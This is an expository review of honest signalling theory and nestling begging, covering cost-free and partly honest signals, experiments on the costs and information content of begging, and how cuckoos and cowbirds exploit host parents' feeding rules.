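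Számadó and colleagues conclude that biologists should give up the handicap principle. Their mathematics refutes the claim that honest signals must be costly, but it does not show that cost-free honest signals are common, because a suitable T can exist on paper without any animal having it. They trace the costs in older models to two added assumptions, that stronger signals cost more and that the lowest-quality signallers do not signal and bear no cost. Honest signals do have a cost where both assumptions hold, and both seem plausible for a cry that starts from silence and gets louder, with the least needy chick staying silent. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar warn in an earlier paper that a measured cost of begging means little until it is compared with the parent's loss and the chick's gain.

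Some experimental evidence from people supports this. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) tested whether a cost to high-quality senders was enough to keep communication honest, or whether the cost had to differ with the sender's condition. The results favoured a cost that differs with condition. The participants were signalling quality, so the test did not cover need.

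Free honest signals deter signallers from faking or exaggerating need but, unlike costly signals, don't deter them from manufacturing it by making themselves needy. In the Sidney game, a healthy signaller that tells the truth gets nothing and loses 0.3. If it could make itself needy and then signal for free, it would receive the resource and lose only 0.1, its half share of the donor's loss. It would therefore gain 0.2 by harming itself. A cost of at least 0.2 on every signal would remove that gain, because signallers with a real need would bear the cost too. This calculation goes beyond the published game, in which chance decides who is needy. It also assumes that becoming needy carries no risk, although a needy signaller that the donor ignored would be in serious trouble.

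### When signals leave both sides worse off

Bergstrom and Lachmann raised a different objection to costly signalling, which is that both sides may do better without any signals, even where honest signalling is stable. Suppose that 40 percent of signallers are needy and that they lose 0.2 by signalling, the smallest loss that keeps the signal honest. The healthy go without help and lose 0.3, so the signaller's average loss is 0.26. The donor gives away the resource 40 percent of the time, for an average loss of 0.08. Adding half of the other side's average loss to each side's own gives the first row of the table.

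| | Donor | Signaller |
|---|---|---|
| Honest signals costing 0.2 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| No signals, donor always gives | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| No signals, donor never gives | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The donor and the signaller both do better if the donor gives every time. Honest signals let the donor avoid helping the healthy, and if signalling caused no loss, the donor's result would be −0.17, which is 0.03 better than always giving. But the donor also bears half of the signaller's average signalling loss of 0.08, and that 0.04 outweighs the 0.03 gain.

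The loss needed to keep a signal honest can exceed the signal's value. The loss depends on how much a healthy signaller would gain by lying, however rare healthy signallers are, whereas the value depends on how often the signal changes what the donor does. If only one signaller in a hundred were healthy, the other 99 would still each have to lose 0.2 so that the donor could recognise the healthy one.

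With the other numbers unchanged, the donor would rather always give than rely on signals if more than a third of signallers are needy. If between a fifth and a third are needy, the donor is better off with signals, but the signaller would still prefer a donor that always gave. If fewer than a fifth are needy, a donor without signals would never give, and both benefit from signals.

Neither side can abandon the costly signal on its own without doing worse. A needy signaller that stopped signalling would look healthy to the donor and lose 0.8, instead of the 0.3 it loses through the signal and its share of the donor's loss. If the donor gave to everyone while needy signallers kept signalling, its result would fall from −0.21 to −0.24. They would have to change together, but the signaller cannot announce the change because the donor takes silence as a sign of health.

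Learning agents that start without a signalling habit may avoid the problem. *Maynard Smith revisited* (2025) trained reinforcement-learning agents on the Sidney game and found that, within a certain range of parameters, they learned to hand over the resource without a signal. Fewer did so as the parameters approached the edge of that range, but most still did.

The objection also applies to games with more than two conditions. In a 1992 version by Johnstone and Grafen, the donor's and signaller's chances of surviving without the resource are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and each knows only its own chance. Bergstrom and Lachmann compared costly honest signals with guesswork, in which the donor receives no signal and gives only if its own chance is high enough. Both sides do better under guesswork whenever relatedness is below about 0.82, which includes parents and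 their young.

### Free but coarse signals

Signals can also be free and honest if they are vague. In *Signaling among relatives. III. Talk is cheap* (1998), Bergstrom and Lachmann showed that free, honest signals in the Sidney game can leave everyone better off than the alternatives studied before. Signallers in a range of conditions pool, meaning they all give the same signal, so the receiver cannot distinguish every level of need and responds to the average condition of the group. At the extreme, everyone pools and the signal carries no information.

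In Johnstone and Grafen's version, suppose that relatedness is 0.5 and there are two free signals, "needy" and "well". The boundary between them is then at a survival chance of 0.93. Donors respond to "needy" if their own chance is above 0.73, and to "well" only if it is above 0.98, so a signaller who chooses "needy" over "well" gains help only from donors between those two figures. For a signaller at 0.93, that help would be worth 0.07. Those donors' average loss, halved for relatedness, is also 0.07, so the signaller does equally well with either signal. Signallers below 0.93 do better to signal "needy", and those above it do better to signal "well".

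| Arrangement, at a relatedness of 0.5 | Donor | Signaller |
|---|---|---|
| Donor never gives | 1.250 | 1.000 |
| Costly, fully honest signals | 1.260 | 1.083 |
| Guesswork | 1.281 | 1.109 |
| Two free signals | 1.283 | 1.117 |

The first three rows come from Bergstrom and Lachmann's 1997 formulas, and the last applies the same equations to the two free signals. Each figure adds one's own survival to half of the other's. Free signals do best on both measures, but they improve very little on guesswork because 93 percent of signallers give the same one. At a relatedness of 0.25, that share would be 98 percent. *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives* criticises free signals in general for carrying relatively little information, especially when relatedness is low.

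In *Signalling among relatives. II. Beyond the Tower of Babel* (1998), Bergstrom and Lachmann found that the game has a large number of signalling equilibria, so biologists cannot predict which one to expect in nature just from knowing that one of them is stable.

### Partly honest signals

Among signallers in the same condition, some may lie while others tell the truth. Scientific American reported that Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger showed in 2013 that this partial honesty can be stable with cheap as well as costly signals. Bergstrom told the magazine that evolution may not be able to reach a stable strategy, and partial honesty may be easier to reach than full honesty.

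This outcome, which theorists call a hybrid equilibrium, arises in the Sidney game when signalling lowers the signaller's payoff too little to keep everyone honest and a donor with no information about need would rather not give. With the numbers used here, the second condition holds only if fewer than 20 percent of potential signallers are needy. Suppose that 10 percent are needy and signalling lowers the signaller's payoff by 0.1. Out of 100 potential signallers, all 10 needy ones signal, and so do 40 of the 90 healthy ones. The donor responds to half of the signals, so on average 5 needy and 20 healthy signallers get help.

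The rate of lying and the rate of response keep each other steady. One signal in five is genuine, and at that rate a donor gains exactly as much on average by responding as it gives up. If more healthy signallers lied, donors would do better to stop responding. Lying lowers a healthy signaller's payoff by 0.1, and donors respond half of the time, raising it by 0.2 when they do, so lying and silence are equally good for it. If donors responded more often, more healthy signallers would lie.

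The signal still carries information. A signaller that stays silent is certainly healthy, and one that signals is twice as likely to be needy as a signaller chosen at random. Whether the donor is deceived depends partly on how deception is defined. Hurd compares the donor to someone in a city where people know that 5 percent of $20 bills are counterfeit and so accept each one for $19 worth of goods.

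Partial honesty can leave the donor worse off than having no signals. In this example the donor's result is −0.20, against −0.175 if there were no signals and it never gave. The signaller does better with partial honesty, at −0.325 against −0.35 without signals. A fully honest signal costing 0.2 would be better for both than either of these outcomes, giving the donor −0.165 and the signaller −0.30.

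Evolution may nevertheless favour partial honesty. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated 1,000 randomly chosen Sidney games in which full honesty was stable. They started each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies and let the more successful strategies spread. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting mixture led to full honesty. Partial honesty evolved much more often in a matching set of games where signalling reduced the signaller's fitness less. When signallers had both a signal that reduced their fitness a little and one that reduced it a lot, partial honesty was the more likely outcome in the vast majority of games. Wagner (2013), in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, also found that full honesty was unlikely to emerge in an economic model where job applicants use education to signal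 their ability.

The results of these simulations depend on how Kane and Zollman chose the parameters. They sampled evenly from all the values that met the conditions for each equilibrium, but values in nature may be distributed differently. Their populations had no mutation or random drift, and each signaller was either needy or healthy. Partial honesty also became unlikely when signalling barely reduced the signaller's fitness. Still, the results weaken the assumption that if an honest signal is stable, evolution will produce it.

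In the field, partial honesty could easily be mistaken for full honesty with some noise, because in both cases signallers that ask are needier on average, with exceptions. Kane and Zollman repeat a suggestion from Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger to look for variation among both signallers and donors. Under partial honesty, healthy signallers should differ in whether they ask, and donors should differ in whether they respond to the same signal.

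## Whether begging in nests is costly and honest

In the models, begging can be honest and costly, honest and cost-free, or only partly honest. To find out which fits real chicks, biologists have measured how much begging harms a chick and how closely it follows the chick's hunger.

### Making chicks beg harder for the same food

In the wild, a chick that begs more will often get more food, which can hide any harm the begging does. The standard experiment separates the effects of begging from those of food. Researchers take siblings of similar size from a nest and feed them by hand in a laboratory. One chick gets its food as soon as it opens its beak. Its sibling has to keep begging, typically for half a minute or a minute, before it gets the same amount. Any difference in growth or health should come from the begging.

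Researchers usually test a nestling's health by injecting a harmless plant protein into the web of its wing and measuring how much the skin swells. More swelling indicates a stronger immune response.

*Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs* (Moreno-Rueda and Redondo, 2012) added a third sibling to the comparison, because a chick that exaggerates in the wild would presumably get extra food. The study tested 24 southern shrike chicks from eight nests for one day. In each trio, one chick begged very little, the second begged for about 30 seconds an hour, and the third begged about as long as the second but ate 30 percent more. The skin swelled by 1.13 mm in the first group, 0.73 mm in the second and 0.77 mm in the third. The difference between the first two groups is large, about 1.6 standard deviations when calculated from the published figures, and the extra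 food barely reduced it.

Begging did not slow the shrikes' growth. The first two groups gained 3.43 g and 3.23 g, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the third gained 4.79 g. An exaggerating shrike would therefore be heavier but have a weaker immune response. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo call this a net physiological cost. Whether the chick loses overall depends on how much the added weight and the weaker immune response each affect its survival, which they did not measure.

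Moreno-Rueda and Redondo report that in earlier experiments, begging reduced growth by 0.81 to 0.98 standard deviations in canaries, magpies and shrikes, but by only 0.06 to 0.19 in house sparrows, ring doves and tree swallows. Diet may explain some of the difference, since begging had reduced growth in their own earlier shrikes when the birds ate puppy food instead of egg.

Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues (2014), in *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging*, suspected that most experiments had been too short, so they studied 81 house sparrow chicks from 21 nests for five days. Chicks that begged more had a weaker immune response after only six hours, and the gap grew from about 0.12 mm in a first skin test to 0.29 mm in a second one that began on the fourth day. Their body condition (weight for a given wing length) did not differ from that of the other chicks for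 the first 36 hours, but it was worse from 48 hours onwards, which had not been detected in two shorter experiments on the same species. They also used more energy over the whole experiment, though the difference was not detectable in any single session.

Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, found no harm in a two-day experiment on 58 spotless starling chicks from 29 nests. The groups did not differ significantly in any of 14 markers, including weight, a stress hormone, seven measures of immunity and five of oxidative stress (damage by reactive molecules and the body's defence against it).

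| | Southern shrike | House sparrow | Spotless starling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicks (nests) | 24 (8) | 81 (21) | 58 (29) |
| Length of experiment | 1 day | 5 days | 2 days |
| Seconds of begging per hour, high and low groups | 30 and 2 | 360 and under 10 | 97 and 27 |
| Immune response of the high group | about a third weaker | weaker from 6 hours | no significant difference |
| Growth or condition of the high group | no significant difference | worse from 48 hours | no significant difference |

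### Why the results are hard to read

Parejo-Pulido and colleagues suspect that earlier experimenters caused some of the harm. Chicks made to beg longer usually also got more noise and prodding, which could raise stress hormones and so weaken immunity. This objection applies to the shrike experiment and even more to the sparrow experiment, in which Soler and colleagues roused one group every ten minutes and the other every thirty. In the starling experiment, both siblings went to every session together and heard the same recording, and their hormone levels did not differ. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues also criticize earlier studies for using only one or two markers of immunity, and most of them for not reporting whether the person measuring the swelling knew each chick's treatment. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo did report, in the shrike paper, that this person did not know.

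The starling result also has weaknesses. The experiment ended about 36 hours after the first session, and the sparrows' condition took longer than that to decline. The sparrows' immune response weakened within six hours, though, so duration does not explain why the immune results disagree. The contrast between the groups was much smaller than in the sparrow experiment. And Parejo-Pulido and colleagues treat every confidence interval that includes zero as evidence of no relevant effect, which is too strong. Their interval for weight extends about 2 g in either direction, in chicks that, judging by their rations, weighed roughly 50 g.

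A more basic difficulty is that honesty depends only on how much begging harms chicks that exaggerate their need, and none of these chicks was exaggerating. A full chick does not beg for an experimenter, so all three experiments used chicks that were ready for a meal and made some of them wait for it. If begging harms every chick equally, as in Godfray's model, the choice of chick does not matter. But begging might harm a full chick more, for instance by disturbing its sleep after a meal or drawing blood away from its gut, and the standard experiment would then miss this extra harm.

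Using drugs to make chicks beg more does not easily solve this problem. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues note that some compounds that increase begging also interfere with immunity. In a magpie experiment that Moreno-Rueda and Redondo discuss, chicks given an appetite stimulant got more food and had a stronger immune response, but they did not beg longer or more intensely than the others.

The amount of begging also affects what these results show. The "high" shrikes begged for 30 seconds an hour, while shrikes in wild nests average about 100. Their weaker immune response is therefore evidence that fairly ordinary begging does harm compared with almost none, but it provides little evidence about exaggerated begging. The "high" starlings did exceed the wild average of 59 seconds an hour, but many wild chicks beg as much. Their good health is evidence against models in which all honest begging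 does substantial physical harm, but not against those in which only dishonest begging does.

None of the three experiments compared how many chicks in each group lived to breed, which is the cost the theory is about. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo did follow their shrikes after returning them, and 92 percent left the nest successfully.

### How much a parent can learn from a display

Begging gets stronger with hunger. In their review of earlier research, *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026) found that hungrier chicks adopted more intense postures in 32 of 33 studies and called more overall in 24 of 27. Evidence on the finer features of calls is more mixed. For example, the rate of calling within a single bout rose with hunger in only 7 of 11 studies.

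Even if chicks beg harder on average as they get hungrier, one chick's begging can be a poor guide to its hunger. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido took two chicks from each of 25 starling nests and filmed them 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. They scored posture from 1, gaping with a bent neck, to 4, fully stretched upwards. The share of displays that included a full stretch rose from 19 percent at 30 minutes to 36 percent at 60 and 48 percent at 90. If a parent considers the three waits equally likely, seeing a full stretch raises the chance that the chick has waited 90 minutes from 33 to 47 percent, but leaves an 18 percent chance that it ate only 30 minutes ago.

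Information theory puts a number on this. Uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possibility. Three equally likely waits give 1.58 bits. Learning whether the chick stretched fully leaves 1.54 bits on average, so the parent has lost about 3 percent of its uncertainty.

That calculation uses the laboratory percentages, but results from wild broods were similar. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido scored 934 feedings at 24 nests and calculated how much each part of the display reduced uncertainty about the time since a chick's last meal. Posture reduced that uncertainty by about 2.5 percent, the order in which the chicks began to beg by less than 1 percent, and the two together by 3.3 to 4.1 percent.

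In the laboratory, the highest posture a chick reached was the best single guide to its hunger. The delay before it gaped had no statistically reliable link with hunger. Calls were weaker guides than posture, and only three of their eleven features changed reliably with hunger. Hungrier chicks called for longer, their lowest notes were higher, and their pitch varied less.

Redondo and Parejo-Pulido trained a computer model to estimate how long a chick had waited by combining features of its begging display, added in roughly the order a parent would perceive them. Accuracy rose sharply with the first two, the delay before calling and the highest posture. Most of the later features added little, but the total length of the display improved accuracy again. However, displays in the laboratory lasted 13 seconds on average, and wild parents delivered food about 4 seconds after arriving, so length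 comes too late to affect that feeding.

(Some timings looked far more informative than this in the laboratory, removing over 40 percent of the uncertainty and in one case nearly all of it. The same timings explained at most 6.4 percent of the variance. The likely reason is that sorting a few hundred displays into percentiles leaves only a handful in each group, and small groups can look informative by chance.)

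Intermediate postures are especially poor guides to hunger. A starling chick usually reaches its highest posture at once and then sinks back, so a half-raised chick may have been fully stretched a few seconds earlier. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido conclude that begging distinguishes only very hungry chicks from well-fed ones. This resembles the free, coarse signals of Bergstrom and Lachmann, although Redondo and Parejo-Pulido think parts of the display may serve mainly to catch a parent's attention. A coarse signal may be enough for starling parents, which delivered a single feeding on 94 percent of visits and so only had to pick one hungry chick.

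These figures probably understate how much begging reveals about need. Smaller chicks reached higher postures than larger ones after the same time without food, so posture may reflect a need for food that the time since the last meal does not measure.

### When parents stop responding

Parents do not always feed the chick that begs most. *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* (Caro, Griffin and colleagues, 2016) combined 306 studies of 143 species. Parents on average favoured chicks that begged more, but in 17 of the 61 species with suitable data they showed no such preference. Hoopoe mothers sometimes push food into the beaks of large, silent chicks while smaller ones beg beside them.

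Caro and colleagues explain the variation by whether parents can expect to feed the whole brood, in which case it makes sense to feed the neediest chick first. When they can't, food given to the weakest chick may be wasted, and parents do better to favour the one most likely to survive. As this explanation predicts, parents in poor conditions, such as a year when prey was scarce, responded less to begging and more to body size and features such as a brightly coloured mouth.

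The evidence about unpredictable environments is less direct. Caro and colleagues treated an environment as unpredictable if the species routinely loses its later-hatched chicks. Parents in those species preferred large chicks more strongly, but they responded to begging about as much as parents in other species. Chicks in poor long-term condition begged more in species that usually raise the whole brood, but there was no general relation between condition and begging in species that usually lose some chicks.

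All of this evidence is correlational and compares different species. Caro and colleagues also offer another explanation for the result in poor conditions. When food is short, every chick may be hungry and beg at a similar rate, so parents have little difference in begging to respond to.

### What keeps chicks from exaggerating more

Relatedness is one possible reason for chicks to beg honestly, since a chick that takes too much harms its future siblings. A second 2016 comparison, by Caro, West and Griffin, seemed to support this, since begging tracked need less closely in species whose parents were unlikely to breed together again. Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, objected that this measure counted divorce as well as death. After a divorce both parents can go on breeding, and two sets of half-siblings are genetically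 worth as much to the chick as one set of full siblings. When they used only the parents' chances of survival, the relation disappeared across the same 63 species.

Their objection to counting divorce is not decisive. A chick's restraint should depend on how much its extra meal harms later young, not on how many later young there are. If the meal means its mother raises one fewer chick later, the chick loses a full sibling if she stays with the father and only a half-sibling if she does not. By that reasoning, both divorce and the death of a parent weaken the incentive to be honest. But Bebbington and Kingma found no sign that a parent's death has an effect, so the case for relatedness remains unproven.

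Competition between siblings has better support. Bebbington and Kingma criticise the comparison but accept its other main finding, that begging is less closely tied to need in species where chicks have more siblings. They also found that pairs likely to stay together have smaller broods, which could explain part of the apparent effect of relatedness. Competition mostly explains why chicks exaggerate. It could also explain why hungrier chicks beg harder, even if parents just feed the most conspicuous chick, because a meal is worth more effort to a hungry chick than to a full one.

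Dishonest begging may also bring in too little food to be worthwhile. Davis, Karpanty and colleagues (2019), in *Begging behavior as an honest signal of need and parent–offspring association*, watched young roseate terns that had left the nest but still depended on their parents. The terns begged more as evening approached, before a night without food, and less as the season went on and they presumably grew more independent. They begged mostly at their own parents, which is expected if other adults seldom feed them. These patterns fit the idea that begging is honest and cheating gains little, but Davis and colleagues inferred hunger from the time of day and did not test how much food a false plea would bring in.

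The same explanation fits the starlings, whose parents also favoured heavier chicks and those in good positions in the nest, so a chick could not control its share by posture alone. Where parents can tell only very hungry chicks from well-fed ones, a small exaggeration brings no extra food. Direct physical harm may also discourage exaggeration in some species, but the experiments do not show that it is what keeps begging honest. Testing any of these explanations properly would require making a well-fed chick beg as if it were starving, then measuring both the extra food it received and its later survival.

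## Brood parasites and the defences of their hosts

Brood parasites leave other animals to raise their young. About one percent of bird species do this by laying their eggs in the nests of other species (Dearborn and Lichtenstein 2002). The hosts incubate the eggs and feed whatever hatches. A female common cuckoo lays one egg in each nest she visits. Her chick usually hatches before the host's own, and within hours, still naked and blind, it pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves. They keep feeding it even as it grows to six times their weight (Davies 1999, *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*).

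A cuckoo chick is unrelated to the birds that feed it, and parasitic chicks that share a nest with host young are unrelated to those too, so kinship does not restrain their begging. The host gains no descendants by feeding any of them, which makes exploitation easier to recognise here than in an ordinary family, where even a greedy chick carries its parents' genes.

Unrelated chicks should therefore beg harder, and Rivers (2013) cites several studies in which parasitic chicks did beg more intensely than other species under similar conditions. But hard begging is not necessarily dishonest. Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) point out that a parasitic chick may beg hard because its begging harms no relatives, or because it is hungrier. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to vary the hunger of both parasitic and host chicks and compare how their begging changes, and few had done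 so by 2004. Dearborn and Lichtenstein think that the begging of cowbirds, a group of American brood parasites, can still carry information about need.

### One chick with the voice of a brood

Reed warblers bring a lone cuckoo chick about as much food as they bring an average brood of their own. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, investigated how one chick manages this. They first replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick of the same weight as a cuckoo. The warblers fed it much less than they would a cuckoo, and about as much as a single chick of their own, so size alone did not explain how much food the cuckoo gets.

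The cuckoo's call was a better candidate. A lone reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a blackbird or thrush chick about once, a whole warbler brood 3.6 times and a single cuckoo 5.6 times. When Davies and colleagues played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside the blackbird and thrush chicks, the warblers fed these chicks as much as they would a cuckoo. Recordings of a warbler brood worked equally well. At nests with ordinary broods, playing cuckoo calls or brood calls also raised feeding, but playing the call of a single warbler chick did not.

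The thrush test is close to the experiment that nobody has yet run on homeostatically coupled agents. The loudspeaker changed only the chick's display, not its hunger, and the warblers brought more food. In the thrush test, however, the experimenters, rather than the chick, controlled the false display.

Kilner, Noble and Davies followed this up in *Nature* in 1999. Over several summers at Wicken Fen in England, they measured chicks' begging in a shed, changed the number of chicks in warbler nests and counted the parents' feeding visits. They found that the parents adjust their feeding to both the total area of open mouths and the rate of calling, which together are a better guide to the brood's need than either alone. A cuckoo can show only one mouth, which has a smaller area than a full brood's mouths combined, and it makes up for this by calling faster than a brood would. Sridhar (2017)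 asked Kilner in an interview, *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, whether cuckoos had a special trick for extracting care, and she answered that "they just tap into the existing rules".

A second signal therefore helped the warblers estimate their own chicks' need more accurately, but gave them little protection against the cuckoo. When a receiver lets one signal make up for a shortfall in another, a signaller can compensate for a weak signal by exaggerating the other. The warblers would be safer if they treated a mismatch between the signals as a warning, since a single warbler chick never makes 5.6 calls a second.

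The cuckoo chick's hunger seems to be real. It has to grow much larger than a warbler chick, and Kilner thinks it would probably starve if it had to share its food with the host's young. Accurately measuring its energy state would confirm that it needs a lot of food. Its call misrepresents how many chicks are in the nest, and the warblers' most harmful mistake is to treat the chick as their own. The cuckoo is therefore closer to an honest signaller with a large appetite than to a well-fed chick that begs.

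It is less clear why the cuckoo chick solicits no more food than a brood of the hosts' own chicks would. Reed warblers can work harder than this for a while, as they do when experimenters enlarge their broods. Davies suggests that overstimulating the hosts may not benefit the cuckoo if it then depends on a feeding rate they cannot sustain. The cuckoo is unrelated to its hosts, but it needs them to stay fit enough to feed it for about five weeks.

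Warbler chicks do not call as fast as cuckoo chicks, although doing so would bring more food to their nest. A cuckoo chick keeps all the food its calling brings, but a warbler chick in a brood of four would make all the effort and share the extra food with three nestmates that had made none.

### False mouths and red mouths

Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species, also throws out its nestmates and faces the same difficulty of begging with only one mouth. *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005) describes how the chick compensates by displaying a patch of bare skin on its wing when a parent arrives with food. Each wing has such a patch, the same yellow as the inside of the chick's mouth. *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda, 2005) examined whether the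 hosts mistake the patch for another open mouth.

According to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*, the chicks got less food after the researchers painted the patches black. The patches do not look much like mouths to a person, but the nest is fairly dark. This experiment is the reverse of the one with the thrushes, because the paint weakened the display without making the chicks any less hungry.

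The patches imitate mouths that do not exist, so they are more plainly false than a fast call. They also exaggerate the chick's need if it shows them just as often when it is full. If it shows them less after a good meal, they misrepresent the size of the brood but are still a fair guide to how much food the nest can use.

Biologists used to attribute the cuckoo's success to the vivid red of its mouth, which they considered a supernormal stimulus, meaning an exaggerated version of a natural signal that brings a stronger response than the natural signal does. Herring gulls, for example, prefer a model egg that is slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own. *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)* (1999) tested the idea by reddening the mouths of some of the hosts' own chicks. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave these chicks no more food than the others. This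 is evidence against the colour explanation, although *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* objects that such experiments ignored how colours look to a bird. The 1999 result also shows that exaggerating a feature of a display works only if the receiver uses that feature to decide how much to give.

### Taking what others beg for

Brown-headed cowbirds usually grow up alongside the host's young, and they can benefit from this even though they share the food with unrelated chicks. In *Brood parasitic cowbird nestlings use host young to procure resources*, Kilner, Madden and Hauber (2004) raised some cowbirds alone in the nests of eastern phoebes and others with two phoebe chicks. The phoebe parents brought more food to the shared nests, and the cowbirds there took most of it, so they ate more and grew faster than the cowbirds raised alone.

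Gloag, Tuero and colleagues (2011), in *The economics of nestmate killing in avian brood parasites*, worked out when company should help. Their model has two parts, the food that the whole brood's begging brings to the nest and the parasite's share of it. For one parasite with N host nestmates, the parasite's intake is

F = P(1 − e^(−m(N + b))) / (1 + N/c)

where P is the most food the parents can deliver and m sets how quickly they approach that limit as begging increases. One parasite stimulates the parents as much as b host chicks would, and it competes for each delivery as well as c host chicks would. The table applies the equation with m = 0.5, the value that Gloag and colleagues use for their own illustrations.

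| Parasite | Intake alone, as a share of P | Intake with two host chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to a host chick (b = 1, c = 1) | 39% | 26% |
| Strong competitor (b = 1, c = 4) | 39% | 52% |
| Strong stimulus (b = 4, c = 1) | 86% | 32% |

The second row resembles the cowbird in a phoebe nest. The last row resembles the common cuckoo, which can match the begging of a whole brood on its own and so gains nothing from sharing the nest.

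Gloag and colleagues then tested the model on shiny cowbirds, a South American species, using two hosts of very different sizes. Adult house wrens weigh 11 to 14 grams, cowbirds 40 to 45 and chalk-browed mockingbirds 70 to 75. They placed cowbirds either alone or with host young, using 15 wren nests and 20 mockingbird nests for each treatment. In wren nests, cowbirds with nestmates were getting more food by the eighth day and gained weight faster. In mockingbird nests, lone cowbirds were getting almost twice as many feeds as those with nestmates. Excluding chicks lost to predators, 6 of the 14 cowbirds raised with mockingbird chicks died, while none of the 14 lone ones did.

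Both hosts brought more food when their own young were present. The cowbirds benefited only where they were big enough to take it. (In nature they benefit less often than these results suggest, because cowbirds in wren nests frequently hatch early and crowd the wren chicks to death within days.)

In the shared nests, a cowbird can exploit the parents without giving any false display. The wren chicks beg according to their hunger, the parents respond to this real need, and the cowbird eats the food they bring. Similarly, a relief agency may respond to an accurate report of hunger in a village, and the strongest family may take most of the grain. To prevent this, the agency would have to track where the food went, since checking the report would only confirm that it was accurate.

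Begging also seems to be easier for cowbird chicks than for host chicks. Audubon's *Necks Built for Begging Help Cowbird Chicks Outcompete Their Nestmates for Food* reports that their neck muscles tire slowly and that they can hold a begging posture more than twice as long as chicks of the prothonotary warbler, a common host. Effort that stops a warbler chick from exaggerating its need may therefore not stop a cowbird. Noise is still a risk to both, because predators more often find nests that broadcast cowbird calls than silent ones.

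### Swallows that fed less

If a cuckoo's begging call were irresistible to any parent bird, it should also work on species that cuckoos seldom use as hosts. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this on barn swallows at a reserve in north-eastern China. The local cuckoos mostly use Oriental reed warblers, and had laid in 62 of 373 warbler nests. An earlier survey there found no cuckoo eggs in 349 swallow nests, though one case a year has been found in a nearby village since 2021.

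Tian and colleagues fixed a loudspeaker within 30 cm of each swallow nest and left the swallows' own chicks in place. The speaker was silent, played the calls of swallow chicks, or played the calls of cuckoo chicks from reed warbler nests. The researchers filmed the parents for an hour under each condition. In 2023 they added calls from a cuckoo that swallows had raised. They used 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and up to 48 in 2023.

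Males made fewer visits during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls. Females made fewer visits only during the calls of cuckoos from reed warbler nests. The researchers had expected the cuckoo calls to increase feeding.

The comparison with silence is weak because the silent hour always came first, so any change during the session could have affected the result. The comparison with swallow calls is better because the playback hours came in random order. But the cuckoo recordings were quieter than the swallow recordings, by about 3.5 decibels for the cuckoos from reed warbler nests and 6 for the one from a swallow nest. If swallows feed more when they hear louder begging, the volume could explain part of the difference in feeding. Tian and colleagues recorded all the calls of the swallow-raised cuckoo from a single chick, about 20 days old, on a phone. So the study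 gives good reason to doubt that cuckoo calls increase feeding in swallows, and weaker evidence that they reduce it. The experiment also tested only an added sound at a nest full of swallow chicks, and swallows elsewhere in China have raised cuckoo chicks until the chicks could fly.

Other species have responded differently to unfamiliar parasites. Tian and colleagues cite a playback experiment in which red-winged blackbirds, an American host of cowbirds, brought more food in response to common cuckoo calls than to cowbird calls. In another, shiny cowbird calls increased feeding by great tits, which are not their hosts. An exaggerated display from an unfamiliar signaller can therefore work well or fail, and the experiments so far are not enough to predict which.

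All the playback experiments faked need by playing recorded calls through a loudspeaker. They show how parents respond to the sound, but provide little evidence about whether the chick that first made it was signalling honestly.

Common cuckoos do not copy their hosts' chicks in every detail. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared the calls of chicks from four host species with those of the cuckoos that specialise in each. Note structure differed between the hosts but not between the cuckoos. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, is more flexible. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes how its newly hatched chicks call like those of its usual host, the superb fairy-wren. When researchers moved the cuckoo chicks to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, their calls changed over the following days to closely resemble those of thornbill chicks.

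### The price of suspicion

Reed warblers never reject a cuckoo chick, but they sometimes throw out a cuckoo egg. In doing so they risk throwing out one of their own, and Davies gives figures for a cuckoo egg that closely matches the warblers'. A clutch has four eggs, and the cuckoo removes one when she lays. A pair that accepts every egg raises four chicks if no cuckoo has visited and none if one has. A pair that tries to reject a cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30 percent of the time. In a parasitised nest, it saves an average of 2.5 of its own eggs when it picks correctly and none otherwise, for an overall average of 1.75. In an unparasitised nest, its mistakes reduce the average from 4 to 3.64.

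If p is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, accepting is worth 4(1 − p) and rejecting is worth 3.64(1 − p) + 1.75p. The two are equal when p is about 17 percent. Davies gives 19 percent, after rounding 3.64 to 3.6. Below that rate, a warbler does better to accept an egg that might be a cuckoo's than to risk losing one of its own. Cuckoos laid in 22 percent of the nests at the study site in 1985 and 9 percent in 1986, and the average for Britain was 6 percent. The warblers accepted 97 percent of well-matched model eggs.

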